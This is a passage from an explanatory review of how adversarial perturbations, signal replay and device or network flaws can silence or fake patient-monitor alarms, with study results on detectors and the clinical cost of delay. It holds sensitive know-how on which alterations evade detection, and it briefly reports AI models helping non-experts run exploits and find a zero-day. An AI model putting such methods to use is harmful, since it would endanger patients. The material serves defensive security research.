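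This can happen without an attacker, for example if someone straps a sensor to the wrong part of the body. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) trained a network to recognise activities from an accelerometer on the chest. It was right 98.8% of the time on chest data and 12.2% of the time on ankle data. Guessing among the 11 activities would have been right about 9% of the time. These figures measure accuracy, not the network's confidence in its wrong answers.

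### Perturbations that look like a heartbeat

Research on attacks against ECG networks goes back to *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019), which *Nature Medicine* published in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. The researchers attacked a network that had won a 2017 competition on single-lead ECGs lasting from 9 to about 60 seconds. The network sorts recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. It classified 88% of test recordings correctly.

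The usual way of computing a perturbation, which researchers developed for images, works poorly on an ECG. It shifts each value up or down without regard to the values next to it. The change can be invisible in a photograph, but on an ECG it adds square steps that no heart produces. Clinicians who compared 100 pairs of original and altered traces identified the altered one 95% of the time.

Han and colleagues therefore removed the steps by replacing each shift with a weighted average of the shifts around it. Smoothing a finished perturbation could also remove much of its effect, so they searched among smooth perturbations from the start. This method changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings it had originally classified correctly.

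The paper gives two example recordings. The network labelled the first as normal rhythm with 99% confidence before the attack and as atrial fibrillation with 100% confidence after it. The label for the second changed from atrial fibrillation to normal rhythm, with 100% confidence both times. Two examples do not establish the average confidence, but the method tends to produce high confidence because the search keeps increasing the network's error after the answer has changed.

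Two specialists, one of them an expert in heart rhythms, then examined 250 pairs of original and altered traces. On average, they judged that both traces showed the same class in 246.5 pairs. They also tried to identify the smoothed trace in 100 pairs and were right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The attack also worked with many slightly different signal values. Han and colleagues made 1,000 versions of one altered recording by adding a little random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. This method still produced a misleading version for 87.6% of the recordings that they had attacked successfully, so an attacker may not need great precision.

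The experiment differs from an attack on a life-critical alarm because none of the four classes is an emergency that kills within minutes, and the researchers had full access to both the network and the recordings. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would find the attack difficult to repeat on a real device because it requires direct access to the data.

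Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, attempted a harder task with the same database and a different network. They chose the wrong answer in advance, for example "normal rhythm" for a recording of atrial fibrillation, and tested all twelve pairings of true and false class. To keep the trace looking natural, they penalised perturbations whose slope changed sharply from one value to the next. The network gave the chosen answer in every attempt for eleven pairings and in 99.7% of attempts for the other.

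Three cardiologists classified 12 original recordings and 36 altered copies in random order. Each gave every altered copy the same label as its original. They attributed the small disturbances to instrument noise and based their labels mainly on the intervals between heartbeats, which the attack had barely changed. Han and colleagues suggest training networks to rely more on coarse features such as these intervals, which might make the networks less vulnerable to such attacks.

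The success rate in *ECGadv* measures how often the model gave the label the attacker chose, not how confident the model was in it. The attack's penalty for missing the chosen class drops to zero as soon as that class has the highest score, so nothing in the method raises the confidence further. Some of the altered recordings may have ended up with nearly tied class scores, as in the second row of the worked example.

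Chen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who cannot see the patient's signal in advance. They computed a perturbation from one recording, shifted it in time at random, passed it through standard ECG filters and added it to 100 other recordings of the same class. The network gave the chosen answer more than 97% of the time on average for every combination. The cardiologists did not examine these recordings, so the test does not show whether these perturbations would also look natural.

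How an altered signal looks matters only if someone looks at the trace. Jia and Liao (2025) argue in *SCAR* that clinicians would dismiss jittery perturbations as interference, and their attack makes larger changes that resemble real disease.

### Movement and breathing

An attacker can silence a fall alarm by making the classifier output any label other than "fall", which researchers call an untargeted attack. Causing a false alarm requires the label "fall" itself. This is a targeted attack, which is usually harder.

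Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested both kinds on accelerometer recordings of everyday activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Their attacker had no access to the inner workings of the target system, so the attacker computed perturbations on one classifier and applied them to another. The table gives results for one of the study's five attack methods, with perturbations computed on a neural network and applied to five other types of classifier.

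| Recordings | Any wrong activity | "Sitting", chosen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, phone at the waist | 84% to 90% | 25% to 42% |
| Daily life, phone and watch | 52% to 80% | 0.1% to 6% |

Another method searches for the smallest change that misleads the original network. It misled that network every time on the laboratory recordings, but misled the other classifiers only 7% to 44% of the time. This fits the worked example, because a change that barely crosses one classifier's boundary may not cross another's.

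The high transfer rates required large changes to the inputs. Sah and Ghasemzadeh allowed each input to change by up to a quarter of its full range. The inputs in this test were 45 summary statistics, not the accelerometer signal itself, so a real attacker would also have to find a signal that produced the altered statistics.

Perturbations transferred much less reliably when the two systems had less in common. Those computed on the laboratory recordings misled a network trained on a different data set at most 40% of the time, and never produced the activity the attacker had chosen. The journal version, *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (2024), reports that targeted attacks succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time, depending on the experiment. Keeping a commercial device's training data private may therefore give some protection, though an attacker who can send the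 device many signals and observe its answers could train a copy of its network.

An attacker who already has the neural network needs to alter only one group of sensors. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports tests on a system with eight groups of sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle. In 96.46% of about 4,800 attempts, altering a single group made the network report the attacker's chosen activity. Sitting and lying down, labels that could plausibly hide a fall, were among the hardest to force, with success rates from 66% to 100% depending on the sensor group.

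In the same experiments, higher confidence went with easier attacks across the 12 activities (a correlation of 0.71), which is a reason not to treat high confidence as a sign of safety. Most of the perturbations' energy lay below 5 hertz, the range of ordinary human movement, so a filter that removes rapid jitter would leave them in place. The exact figures should be read with some caution because the paper gives the network's accuracy on unaltered data as 94.3% in one place and 98.2% in another.

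*Adversarial Attack and Defense for WiFi-based Apnea Detection System* (Ambalkar, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a breathing monitor that needs no sensor on the body. A small computer records the WiFi signal from a router. Breathing movements alter the paths the radio waves take, and a neural network detects apnoea from the resulting pattern. It was 85% accurate on unaltered data. A one-step attack lowered this to about 40%, and two attacks that refine the perturbation over several steps lowered it to 29% and 25%. Training on altered examples raised the lowest figure to 51%.

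If the network chooses only between apnoea and normal breathing, 25% accuracy is worse than random guessing, which means the attack reversed most of the answers. But accuracy counts both missed apnoea and false alarms, so these figures do not show how many dangerous pauses in breathing would go unreported. Ambalkar and colleagues also had full access to the network and altered its input data directly, without transmitting anything over the air.

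## Where can the signal be altered, and who could do it?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers controlled the numbers the classifier received. An attacker on a ward would first have to reach the signal somewhere between the patient's skin and the program that raises the alarm. The location matters because every later step uses the altered signal.

| Point of access | What an attacker needs | What the alteration can change |
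|---|---|---|
| Sensor and wiring | Contact with the sensor or cable, or a transmitter nearby | Bedside alarm, central alarm and stored recording |
| Device software | A software flaw, reachable over the network or at the device | Everything the device displays, sends or sounds |
| Hospital network | A connection to the monitor's network and knowledge of its data format | Central alarm and central recording, but not the bedside monitor |
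| Phone app or cloud service | A software flaw or someone else's login | Alarms and records that the app or service produces |

The man in the invented case had no bedside monitor, so an alteration anywhere between his patches and the server would have changed his only alarm.

### The sensor and its wiring

*Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack on a live signal by adding small electrical disturbances to a healthy volunteer's ECG before a computer digitized it. The target was the researchers' own version of a neural network that sorts single heartbeats into five classes, with 93.4% accuracy.

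There is no time to compute a new perturbation for each heartbeat in a live signal, so the team prepared short perturbations in advance, designed to work on any beat and at any point within it. The perturbations also had to pass through the usual ECG filters and be small enough that the software did not count them as extra heartbeats.

One perturbation was designed to get beats labeled "supraventricular", meaning a premature beat that starts above the ventricles, and the other to get them labeled "ventricular". In simulation they succeeded on 65.4% and 56.2% of beats. On the volunteer, the researchers injected each perturbation 40 times in two minutes and repeated the trial ten times. On average, about five more beats than usual were labeled supraventricular and about three more ventricular, or 12% and 8% of the injections. Ono and colleagues suspect that hardware noise and an imperfect fit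 to the changing length of each heartbeat caused the lower success rates.

An attack that works on 8% of injections would almost never create a ventricular tachycardia alarm. If the alarm needs five ventricular beats in a row and each injection succeeds independently, a given run of five succeeds about three times in a million. Ono and colleagues did not test the opposite attack, which would hide ventricular beats. If it hid one in eight, the monitor would still count five in a row after seven or eight beats on average, so the alarm would sound a few beats late.

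The count of three successes understates the disruption, because the attack caused misclassifications far more often than it produced the intended label. When the researchers aimed for "ventricular", the number of beats labeled something other than "normal" rose from about 12 to about 48 per trial.

The attackers in Ono and colleagues' experiment knew everything about the classifier but still left visible noise on the ECG trace. The researchers concede that a specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious.

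An attacker may be able to alter a sensor signal with radio waves, without touching the wiring. *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling* (2022) explains that sensor signals often measure only a few millivolts, which makes them easier to disturb than digital signals of a few volts. It cites work by Kune and colleagues, who used electromagnetic signals to alter ECG measurements and to make implanted heart devices deliver inappropriate shocks. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019) dates that result to 2013 and credits it with starting a wave of similar research. Encryption does not prevent these attacks, because the false signal enters before the device converts the measurement into data it could encrypt.

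Radar-based patient monitors have no wires to the body. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reports that Rodriguez and colleagues forged heartbeat and breathing signals in attacks on such systems.

### The device software

Whoever controls the software inside a monitor can change the signal, the figures on the screen or the alarm. The best-documented recent case is the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside monitor that tracks the ECG, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, temperature and breathing. Other companies resell it under their own names.

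On 30 January 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000 patient monitor. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* describes several flaws, one of which lets an attacker take control of the monitor by sending it specially formed messages over the network. By default, the monitor also sends unencrypted patient data to a fixed internet address. Another function downloads files from a fixed internet address and copies them over the monitor's own software.

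CISA and the security company Claroty disagree about that last function. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) argues that it is very unlikely to be an ordinary update mechanism. The monitor does not check where the files come from or whether anyone has tampered with them, and it keeps no record of what it overwrites, so a hospital cannot know which software its monitors are running. The address belongs to a university, not to the manufacturer. CISA's analysts saw the monitor try to connect but never saw the address respond.

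In *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, Claroty bought a monitor and reached a different conclusion. The manual prints the address and tells hospitals to assign it to their central station. Claroty infers that the manufacturer meant the monitor to contact a computer inside the hospital and carelessly chose an address that also exists on the public internet. Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the device as it booted. CISA's revised advisory lists that method separately and says a user can also start an update from the menu.

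An insecure design seems more likely than a deliberate backdoor, because the printed address is good evidence against concealment and careless engineering would explain the missing checks as well as malice would. The distinction matters more for judging the manufacturer's intent than for assessing the patient's risk. Claroty had already exploited the design at a conference in 2022, where it faked a patient's vital signs and staged a ransom attack that disabled the monitor. The message flaw is not part of this dispute, and exploiting it requires no action by anyone at the bedside.

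The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) states that the agency knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths related to the flaws. CISA also had no reports of public exploitation. This is somewhat weaker evidence that the flaws have not been exploited than it sounds, because investigators would find little trace of tampering on a monitor that does not record changes to its own software.

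Such a device can be hard to repair. Contec's patch, announced in July 2025, removes networking altogether, so staff can read the monitor only when they are with the patient. By then the FDA had issued a Class II recall, the middle category of severity, according to a letter to the agency from US senator Tom Cotton (2026).

Earlier, in January 2020, the FDA warned of flaws in certain GE Healthcare central stations and in the servers that receive signals from patients' wireless monitors. The American Hospital Association (2020) reported that an attacker could remotely silence alarms or generate false ones. The attacker would not have needed to alter the signal. The FDA knew of no harm in that case either.

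### The hospital network

McAfee's *80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds* describes a 2018 demonstration in which the security company falsified vital signs as they travelled from a bedside monitor to a central station. The researchers bought both devices, which were built around 2004, and several local hospitals confirmed that they still used those models. A simulator supplied the heartbeat, so no patient took part.

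The monitor sent its readings unencrypted, and the station did not properly verify where they came from. The team first replaced the monitor with a substitute that reported a steady 80 beats a minute, which could hide an emergency. In a second test, the team left the monitor connected and replaced its readings on the network so that the station displayed a heart rate of 180, which could create the appearance of an emergency. Neither test involved a computed perturbation.

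In the second test, the bedside monitor still showed the true heartbeat, so a nurse who walked to the bed would have seen the discrepancy. In the first, the bedside alarm was gone as well. Replacing the monitor briefly interrupts the connection, but Shaun Nordeck, a doctor who advised the team, thought staff would probably overlook this because patients often disconnect an ECG by moving or changing clothes.

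McAfee's attacker had to be connected to the same network and understand how the two devices communicate. The equipment was already about 14 years old at the time, so the result does not show that current monitors have the same weakness. But old weaknesses persist in hospitals. *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026) gives the average time to apply a critical security update to hospital equipment as 491 days. The figure comes from a company announcement about a project to speed up such updates.

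Researchers who simulate attacks usually assume this kind of access. The attacker in *DSTAN-Med* (2026) can intercept unencrypted data, take over a gateway that relays readings from many devices, or imitate a wearable sensor over its short-range radio link. None of these attacks requires contact with the patient or knowledge of the software that checks readings for tampering.

An attacker's position on the network also determines how many signals they can change together. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins distinguish attackers who alter one device's stream, those who alter the ECG and PPG independently, and those who alter both so that they agree. Someone at a finger clip would normally reach only the PPG. Someone who controls a gateway might reach both signals, and could then create an alarm even under a rule that requires the two to agree.

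### Phone apps, home monitors and cloud services

For home care, the evidence is mainly published flaws, without demonstrations that an alarm changed. In July 2025, CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* warned that an attacker could manipulate the functions of a home monitor for people with implanted heart devices. CISA rates the attack as low in complexity but, unlike the Contec flaws, does not list it as remotely exploitable. Medtronic (2025) published its own bulletin on the same day as CISA's warning and added the final security updates in May 2026.

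A phone app adds another place where an attacker could alter a reading before anyone sees it. Flaws in the Mira hormone monitor and its Android app could let an attacker modify a user's health information, according to Security Arsenal's *CISA ICSMA-26-223-01* (2026), a summary of an August 2026 CISA advisory. A hormone reading does not trigger a life-critical alarm, but a wearable heart monitor that relies on a phone passes its data through the same kinds of software.

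Central software combines data from many patients. In a security advisory, Spacelabs Healthcare (2026) reports a flaw in Sentinel, a system that hospitals use to manage heart recordings. An attacker could read and write files and run programs on it without logging in. This would threaten stored recordings first. Whether it could affect a live alarm depends on how a hospital connects its systems.

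### Who might do it

The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists its alerts on medical devices since 2013. In none of these cases does the agency know of a patient injured or killed by a cybersecurity incident, or of a device in clinical use that was deliberately targeted. Attackers who target hospitals mostly want money or data. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) cites a Los Angeles hospital that paid attackers $17,000 in bitcoin. In Poland, one in five serious cyber incidents now involves health care, and so far these incidents have leaked data but not manipulated devices, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nie tylko kradzież danych* (2026).

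Ono and colleagues examine who would gain from a false ECG in particular:

- A patient might hide an arrhythmia to avoid the cost of treatment. Patients can handle the device for long periods but probably know little about the classifier.
- A member of staff might invent an arrhythmia to bill for unnecessary procedures. Staff maintain the devices and may have access to details of the classifier.
- A manufacturer could build the alteration into the device, perhaps in league with a hospital.
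- An insurer or pharmacy might profit most, but would need an accomplice with access to the device.

They consider hospital staff the most likely attackers because the wiring attack requires both the device and inside knowledge. Staff are also the people who would otherwise notice the noise on the trace. This ranking doesn't apply to a software flaw like Contec's, which someone could exploit without working at the hospital or knowing anything about a classifier.

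AI models are reducing the skill needed for the software and network routes. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), a bulletin from a group that shares threat information among health organisations, reports that Anthropic's model lets non-experts carry out complex exploits. Medcrypt's *What an AI-Discovered Zero-Day Means for Medical Device Security* (2026) raises the same concern about medical devices, after criminals used an AI model to find an unknown flaw in widely used administration software.

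### Are there simpler ways to do harm?

Someone who can handle a patient's electrodes can also unplug them, and someone who controls a central station can switch off its alarms, so an attacker with either kind of access may have no reason to mislead a classifier. The McAfee and Claroty demonstrations partly support this view, since both teams simply substituted false readings. A computed perturbation is mainly useful to an attacker who can add to the signal but not replace it, or who needs the altered trace to pass a clinician's inspection.

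One reply is that a falsified signal leaves less trace. Unplugged ECG leads set off a warning tone on the San Francisco monitors, but a replayed normal rhythm would not. If an attacker only switches off the alarm, the stored recording still shows ventricular tachycardia, so an investigator can see that an alarm was due. If the attacker instead alters the signal before the system stores it, the recording shows a normal rhythm.

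This advantage is limited. The FDA said that a direct attack through the GE flaws might also go undetected, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA issues cybersecurity alert on GE Healthcare medical devices*. Falsified signals can also be conspicuous, as the noise in Ono and colleagues' experiment was.

A network attack could also affect many patients at once. The FDA warned that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable Contec monitor on a network at the same time, which no one could do by unplugging electrodes. But the same flaws could also crash all the monitors, so the scale is a reason to worry about the access itself, whether or not the attacker falsifies readings. Staff would notice a ward of blank screens at once and go to the beds, while plausible false readings might mislead them until someone compared a screen with the patient. Someone is likely to notice a mismatch sooner if the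 attacker targets more patients.

Fraud gives an attacker the clearest reason to alter a signal rather than disable the monitor. Someone who wants to bill for treating an arrhythmia needs a recording that shows one, and a disabled monitor would not produce it. The target would usually be a diagnostic recording, but if the same signal also feeds an alarm, the fraud could unintentionally silence or trigger that alarm. An extortionist has less reason to alter the signal, because the hospital must notice the attack before it will pay a ransom, and locking the monitors is a simpler way to get its attention than falsifying a heartbeat.

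## How often does an altered signal silence an alarm, and does anything notice?

McAfee and Claroty showed that someone can replace a monitor's readings, but neither company counted how many alarms would change. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins counted them, using stored recordings from intensive care. For every stretch of signal they altered, they asked whether the alarm would have sounded on the true signal.

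### How the benchmark works

The recordings come from the 2015 PhysioNet challenge. Of the 750 that competitors received, 627 contain both an ECG and a PPG. Experts had judged the bedside alarm true in 231 of these and false in 396. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins cut the recordings into overlapping ten-second windows and chose up to two clean windows from before the alarm in each recording, for a total of 1,173 windows to alter.

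Some of the alterations replay an earlier piece of signal from the same patient or someone else. Others insert made-up values: a brief spike, a frozen reading, a slow drift or a constant offset. The made-up values either stay within a plausible range for that window or go beyond it.

The simulated attackers alter one signal, both signals separately, or both in coordination so they stay consistent. One coordinated method, joint replay, replays the same earlier moment in both signals. Another, rate warping, stretches or compresses four seconds of both signals by 5% to 35%, so the heart appears to beat more slowly or faster.

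Altogether this produced about 163,000 altered windows. They are all variants of the same 1,173 originals, so they provide much less evidence than 163,000 independent windows would.

Two simple programs, which the study calls reference monitors, then decide whether an alarm sounds. Both use the challenge's triggers for asystole, extreme bradycardia and extreme tachycardia. One program uses only the ECG, while the other applies an agreement rule to the ECG and the PPG.

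### What the agreement rule gains and loses

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins first ran both monitors on unaltered signals, using the window that ends when the bedside alarm goes off. The last row of the table covers ordinary windows from earlier in the recordings.

| Unaltered window | ECG-only monitor sounds | Agreement monitor sounds |
|---|---|---|
| True asystole | 88% | 65% |
| True extreme bradycardia | 85% | 56% |
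| True extreme tachycardia | 82% | 20% |
| False asystole alarm | 52% | 4.5% |
| False bradycardia alarm | 42% | 0% |
| False tachycardia alarm | 40% | 20% (one of five) |
| Ordinary window | 15% | 3.7% |

The agreement rule removes nearly all false asystole and bradycardia alarms, but it also misses many real emergencies. It does worst on tachycardia, because the program that finds pulses in the PPG is least reliable when the heart beats fast.

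Neither monitor would be acceptable at a bedside. An alarm on 15% of ordinary ten-second windows is nearly one false alarm a minute, and a monitor that misses four in five extreme tachycardias is of little use. The two programs still allow a fair comparison of the clean and altered signals, because each applies the same rule to both.

### How many alarms disappear

Measuring suppression requires windows in which an alarm would have sounded, so the researchers also altered windows that extend past the bedside alarm in recordings where that alarm was true. On the clean versions of these windows, the ECG-only monitor sounded 125 alarms and the agreement monitor sounded 47.

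The next table shows the share of those alarms that each alteration silenced and the share of previously quiet windows in which it created an alarm.

| Alteration | Silenced, ECG-only | Silenced, agreement | Created, ECG-only | Created, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG replay | 0% | 38% | 0% | 1% |
| PPG, out-of-range values | 0% | 45% | 0% | 6% |
| ECG replay | 36% | 26% | 6% | under 1% |
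| ECG, out-of-range values | 23% | 40% | 41% | 2% |
| Both replayed separately | 23% | 36% | 2% | 1% |
| Joint replay | 32% | 48% | 6% | 1% |
| Rate warping | 19% | 24% | 8% | 3% |
| Both, coordinated out-of-range values | 23% | 28% | 40% | 37% |

An attacker who controls only the PPG can't affect the ECG-only monitor, but can silence alarms under the agreement rule. Replaying two seconds of an earlier pulse silenced 38% of them.

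Altering two seconds of the signal can be enough to silence an alarm, because each alarm requires an unbroken pattern. The asystole alarm requires a four-second gap between beats, so a single pulse in the middle of a five-second pause prevents it. The bradycardia alarm requires five beats in a row at under 40 a minute, which take at least six seconds. The tachycardia alarm requires 17 in a row at over 140, which take about seven seconds at rates just above that limit. A short stretch of normal pulse will often interrupt either sequence.

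Rate warping works on readings near a limit. If the true heart rate is 150 and the attacker slows the signals by 10%, the monitor reads about 136, which is below the tachycardia limit of 140.

These figures count alarms lost within a ten-second window. A real monitor runs continuously, so if the emergency continued, its alarm might still sound a few seconds after a short replay ended. To keep the alarm silent, an attacker would have to keep altering the signal.

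The percentages also do not show that the agreement monitor performs worse overall. On clean signals, its agreement rule already silenced 78 alarms relative to the ECG-only monitor, more than the attack did, and some of those alarms may have been unwarranted. After joint replay, about 85 alarms remain on the ECG-only monitor and about 25 on the agreement monitor.

Small differences between rows mean little. The ECG-only monitor ignores the PPG, so the three replays that include the ECG are almost the same attack on it, yet they silenced 36%, 23% and 32% of its alarms. The agreement monitor's figures are even less certain. The 38% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way if the monitor's 47 alarms were independent, but up to three windows can come from one recording, so the 47 may represent as few as 16 recordings. The veto is well established because it follows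 from the monitor's rule, but its size is uncertain. The data also don't show that joint replay silences more alarms than PPG replay.

The agreement rule protects well against false alarms if the attacker controls only one signal. Out-of-range ECG values created an alarm in 41% of quiet windows on the ECG-only monitor and in 2% on the agreement monitor. An attacker who controlled both signals created alarms on the agreement monitor 37% of the time.

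### Does anything notice?

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested six learned detectors, which were trained only on normal windows and score how unusual a new window looks. One, an Isolation Forest, uses 22 summary measurements, two of which describe how the ECG and PPG move together. The other five are neural networks that try to reconstruct or predict the signal, and a large error marks the window as suspicious. A seventh method, the coherence check, compares the heart rate with the pulse rate and checks that a pulse follows each heartbeat within 80 to 600 milliseconds, without using a neural network.

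The detectors were good at finding crude alterations. With a threshold meant to flag 10% of normal windows, the six learned detectors found 89% to 98% of the PPG windows with sustained out-of-range values. They found 38% to 68% of the windows with sustained made-up values in the plausible range. The best detector found only 20% of the windows with replayed PPG.

Coordinated alterations were even harder to detect. The study measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered window a higher score than a clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers compared each altered window with its own original, all seven detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on joint replay and rate warping. Joint replay silenced 48% of the agreement monitor's alarms, and rate warping silenced 24%.

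A replay contains real heartbeats, so a detector that looks for unnatural shapes finds none. Joint replay and rate warping change both signals together, which leaves little mismatch between them to detect. The coherence check was designed to detect mismatches but still did little better on PPG replay, with an AUROC of 0.56. Beat timing in intensive-care patients varies so much within ten seconds that a two-second replay does not stand out.

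Brief spikes were also hard to detect, but they did less harm. They lasted three to five signal values and silenced between 2% and 17% of the agreement monitor's alarms, since changing one beat rarely affects a rule that counts five or 17 beats. Missing a replay therefore matters more for patients than missing a spike, and an average detection rate across all attacks would hide this difference.

A detector that responds to a mismatch may not identify its cause. The Isolation Forest flagged 26% of windows with sensor faults or monitor errors, compared with 5% of normal ones, because a loose electrode, like an attack, breaks the link between ECG and PPG. In a separate test, the researchers used one detector per signal to identify which of the two an attacker had altered. This method was right 86% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time for replays, where guessing would be right 50% of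 the time.

Some published detectors score much higher, but on easier tests. Cai and Venkatasubramanian (2018), in *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems*, report over 98% accuracy at detecting an altered ECG. They compare the ECG with a blood pressure signal that they assume the attacker cannot alter, and they exclude replays of the patient's own past recordings. Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT*, report an F1 score of 94.3%, but all their data come from one person.

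That person's data belong to WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a public collection of vital signs and network traffic that Ugwuabonyi and Perkins audited. A classifier found every attack in the collection when given identifiers such as the sending device's hardware address, but only 55% without them. Alkhammash and colleagues injected their own attacks into the vital signs, so reliance on these identifiers does not explain their score, but it is a reason to distrust near-perfect results from the collection's original attacks.

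### When a real emergency looks like an attack

A detector trained only on normal signals can flag an unusual window but can't identify the cause, which staff need to know. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins therefore trained another classifier, a random forest, on labelled examples of attacks, sensor faults and genuine emergencies. It did very well on attacks, with an F1 score of 0.97, but it recognised only two of the 92 genuine emergency windows in the test recordings. It labelled 71 of them as attacks and 19 as faults.

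The attack score looks so good partly because the test contained about 6,400 altered windows. Emergencies were rare in training too, with 622 windows in the whole data set. The researchers created more training examples by cutting the emergencies into more closely spaced windows, but this raised the F1 score for emergencies only from zero to 0.22. To check whether the classifier was relying on a window's position in the recording, they placed attacks in the same positions as emergencies. The classifier then labelled 87 of the 92 emergencies as attacks.

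How dangerous this is depends on what the system does with the label. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-monitoring system in which a detector inspects each measurement before a neural network uses it. If the detector flags a measurement, the system withholds it from the network, and the patient may review it or the device may measure again. That may be tolerable for a glucose reading that the device repeats every five minutes, but a patient whose heart has stopped can't review a reading or wait five minutes for another.

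If a hospital had muted every alarm that the random forest attributed to an attack or a fault, it would have muted 90 of the 92 emergencies with no attacker present, a far larger share than any attack in the study silenced. Nobody has proposed using the classifier this way, but the comparison shows that a defence could do more harm than the threat. If the alarm still sounded but carried a tampering warning, staff might check the equipment before the patient. Elnawawy and colleagues also link false flags to slower responses to later alerts that need action.

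### How far the results reach

The benchmark covers three alarms based on heart rate. It leaves out ventricular tachycardia and fibrillation, which a program must recognise from the shape of the beats, so it does not cover the alarm in the invented case. Commercial monitors use more elaborate processing than the two reference programs, so no one can infer from these results how a particular product would behave.

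Some of the study's other limits probably make attacks look harder to detect than they are. The researchers did not tune the detectors and gave them only ten seconds of signal at a time. They describe the detectors' failure to catch replayed signals as a weakness of current general-purpose detectors, not a fundamental limit. Longer stretches of signal might reveal a repeated segment, and cryptographic authentication could show that someone had changed the data in transit.

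Other limitations favor the detector instead. All the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could try variations until one passed the detector. The recordings have no patient identifiers, so the same patient may appear in both the training and the test data, which tends to make a detector's test results look better.

*DSTAN-Med*, which uses the same four shapes of made-up signal, reports that its detector finds 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points more attacks than the best competing detector on three other data sets. That improvement would not by itself solve the problem of replays, and detection scores alone do not show how many alarms an undetected attack would silence.

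### Changed alarms and confident errors

Both reference monitors find beats and apply fixed limits, and neither is a classifier that outputs a confidence score. The benchmark therefore measures how often an altered signal changes an alarm, but not how often it makes a classifier confidently wrong. Han and colleagues' attacks on ECG networks involved no alarm. To link confident misclassification to changed alarms, an experiment would have to record the classifier's confidence on each altered signal and count the alarms that change.

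*Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) reports a similar case, with insulin instead of heartbeats. In its simulated artificial pancreas, a controller doses insulin and a neural network checks whether each command is safe. A tiny computed change to the network's input turned one answer from "unsafe" with 93.39% confidence into "safe" with 99.98%. In a real device, that could let a harmful dose through.

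In the same paper, attacks computed on a substitute network changed up to 23% of the answers of one type of safety monitor, and attacks with full access to the target changed about twice as many. These figures combine lost warnings with false ones, and the paper gives the confidence for only the one example, so it does not show how many warnings were replaced by a confident "safe".

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) reports a related attack that altered glucose readings on their way from a sensor to a phone app. The attack succeeded if a learned predictor then indicated high glucose when the patient's glucose was low. The success rate ranged from 28% to 100%, depending on the patient and on whether the reading followed a meal. An average over patients would hide that some are much easier to attack than others.

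Confident errors can silence heart alarms even without an attacker. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, trained an alarm filter on 498 of the 2015 challenge recordings. The filter wrongly classified 65 of 158 true alarms as false. Counting the false alarms it classified as true, it made 117 errors, 85 of them with more than 80% confidence. A rule that sent alarms for review only when confidence fell below 80% would have missed those 85. The filter rejected one true asystole alarm with 99.35% confidence, possibly because a stopped heart and a disconnected sensor can both produce a flat line. It keeps far fewer true alarms than the best filters do, so its error count is not typical.

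*RobustSeiz* (2026) presents a framework for auditing how seizure detectors that read the EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, perform under noise and adversarial perturbations.

Much of what is needed to test this on heart alarms already exists. Syed and Yasaei built a filter for these alarms, and running it on altered copies of its test recordings would show how confident it is and which alarms change. They have already tested it on degraded signals. Their network also scores how reliable the signals are, and this score responded to damage that barely changed the alarm probability. But letting the filter silence an alarm only when the reliability score was high enough did not improve its results on clean or degraded signals.

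## What happens to patients and staff when the alarm is wrong?

A silenced alarm harms a patient by delaying treatment. A false alarm can lead to treatment the patient does not need or take staff away from someone else who needs them.

### What a delay costs

Delay is most harmful when the heart has stopped pumping. Cell damage begins within 60 to 90 seconds, and without chest compressions irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes, according to *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 review.

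Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 people in the Netherlands who collapsed with ventricular fibrillation outside hospital, in front of a witness. The first shock stopped the fibrillation in 93% of those who received it within six minutes of the emergency call, but in only 75% of those who waited more than 16 minutes. Each extra minute was associated with a 6% relative drop in the chance of leaving hospital alive. Compounded over ten minutes, that would cut a 50% chance of survival, roughly the average in the study, to about 27%. Most of these patients (84%) received chest compressions before the ambulance arrived. A patient whose alarm stays silent receives none until someone finds them, so their chances probably fall faster.

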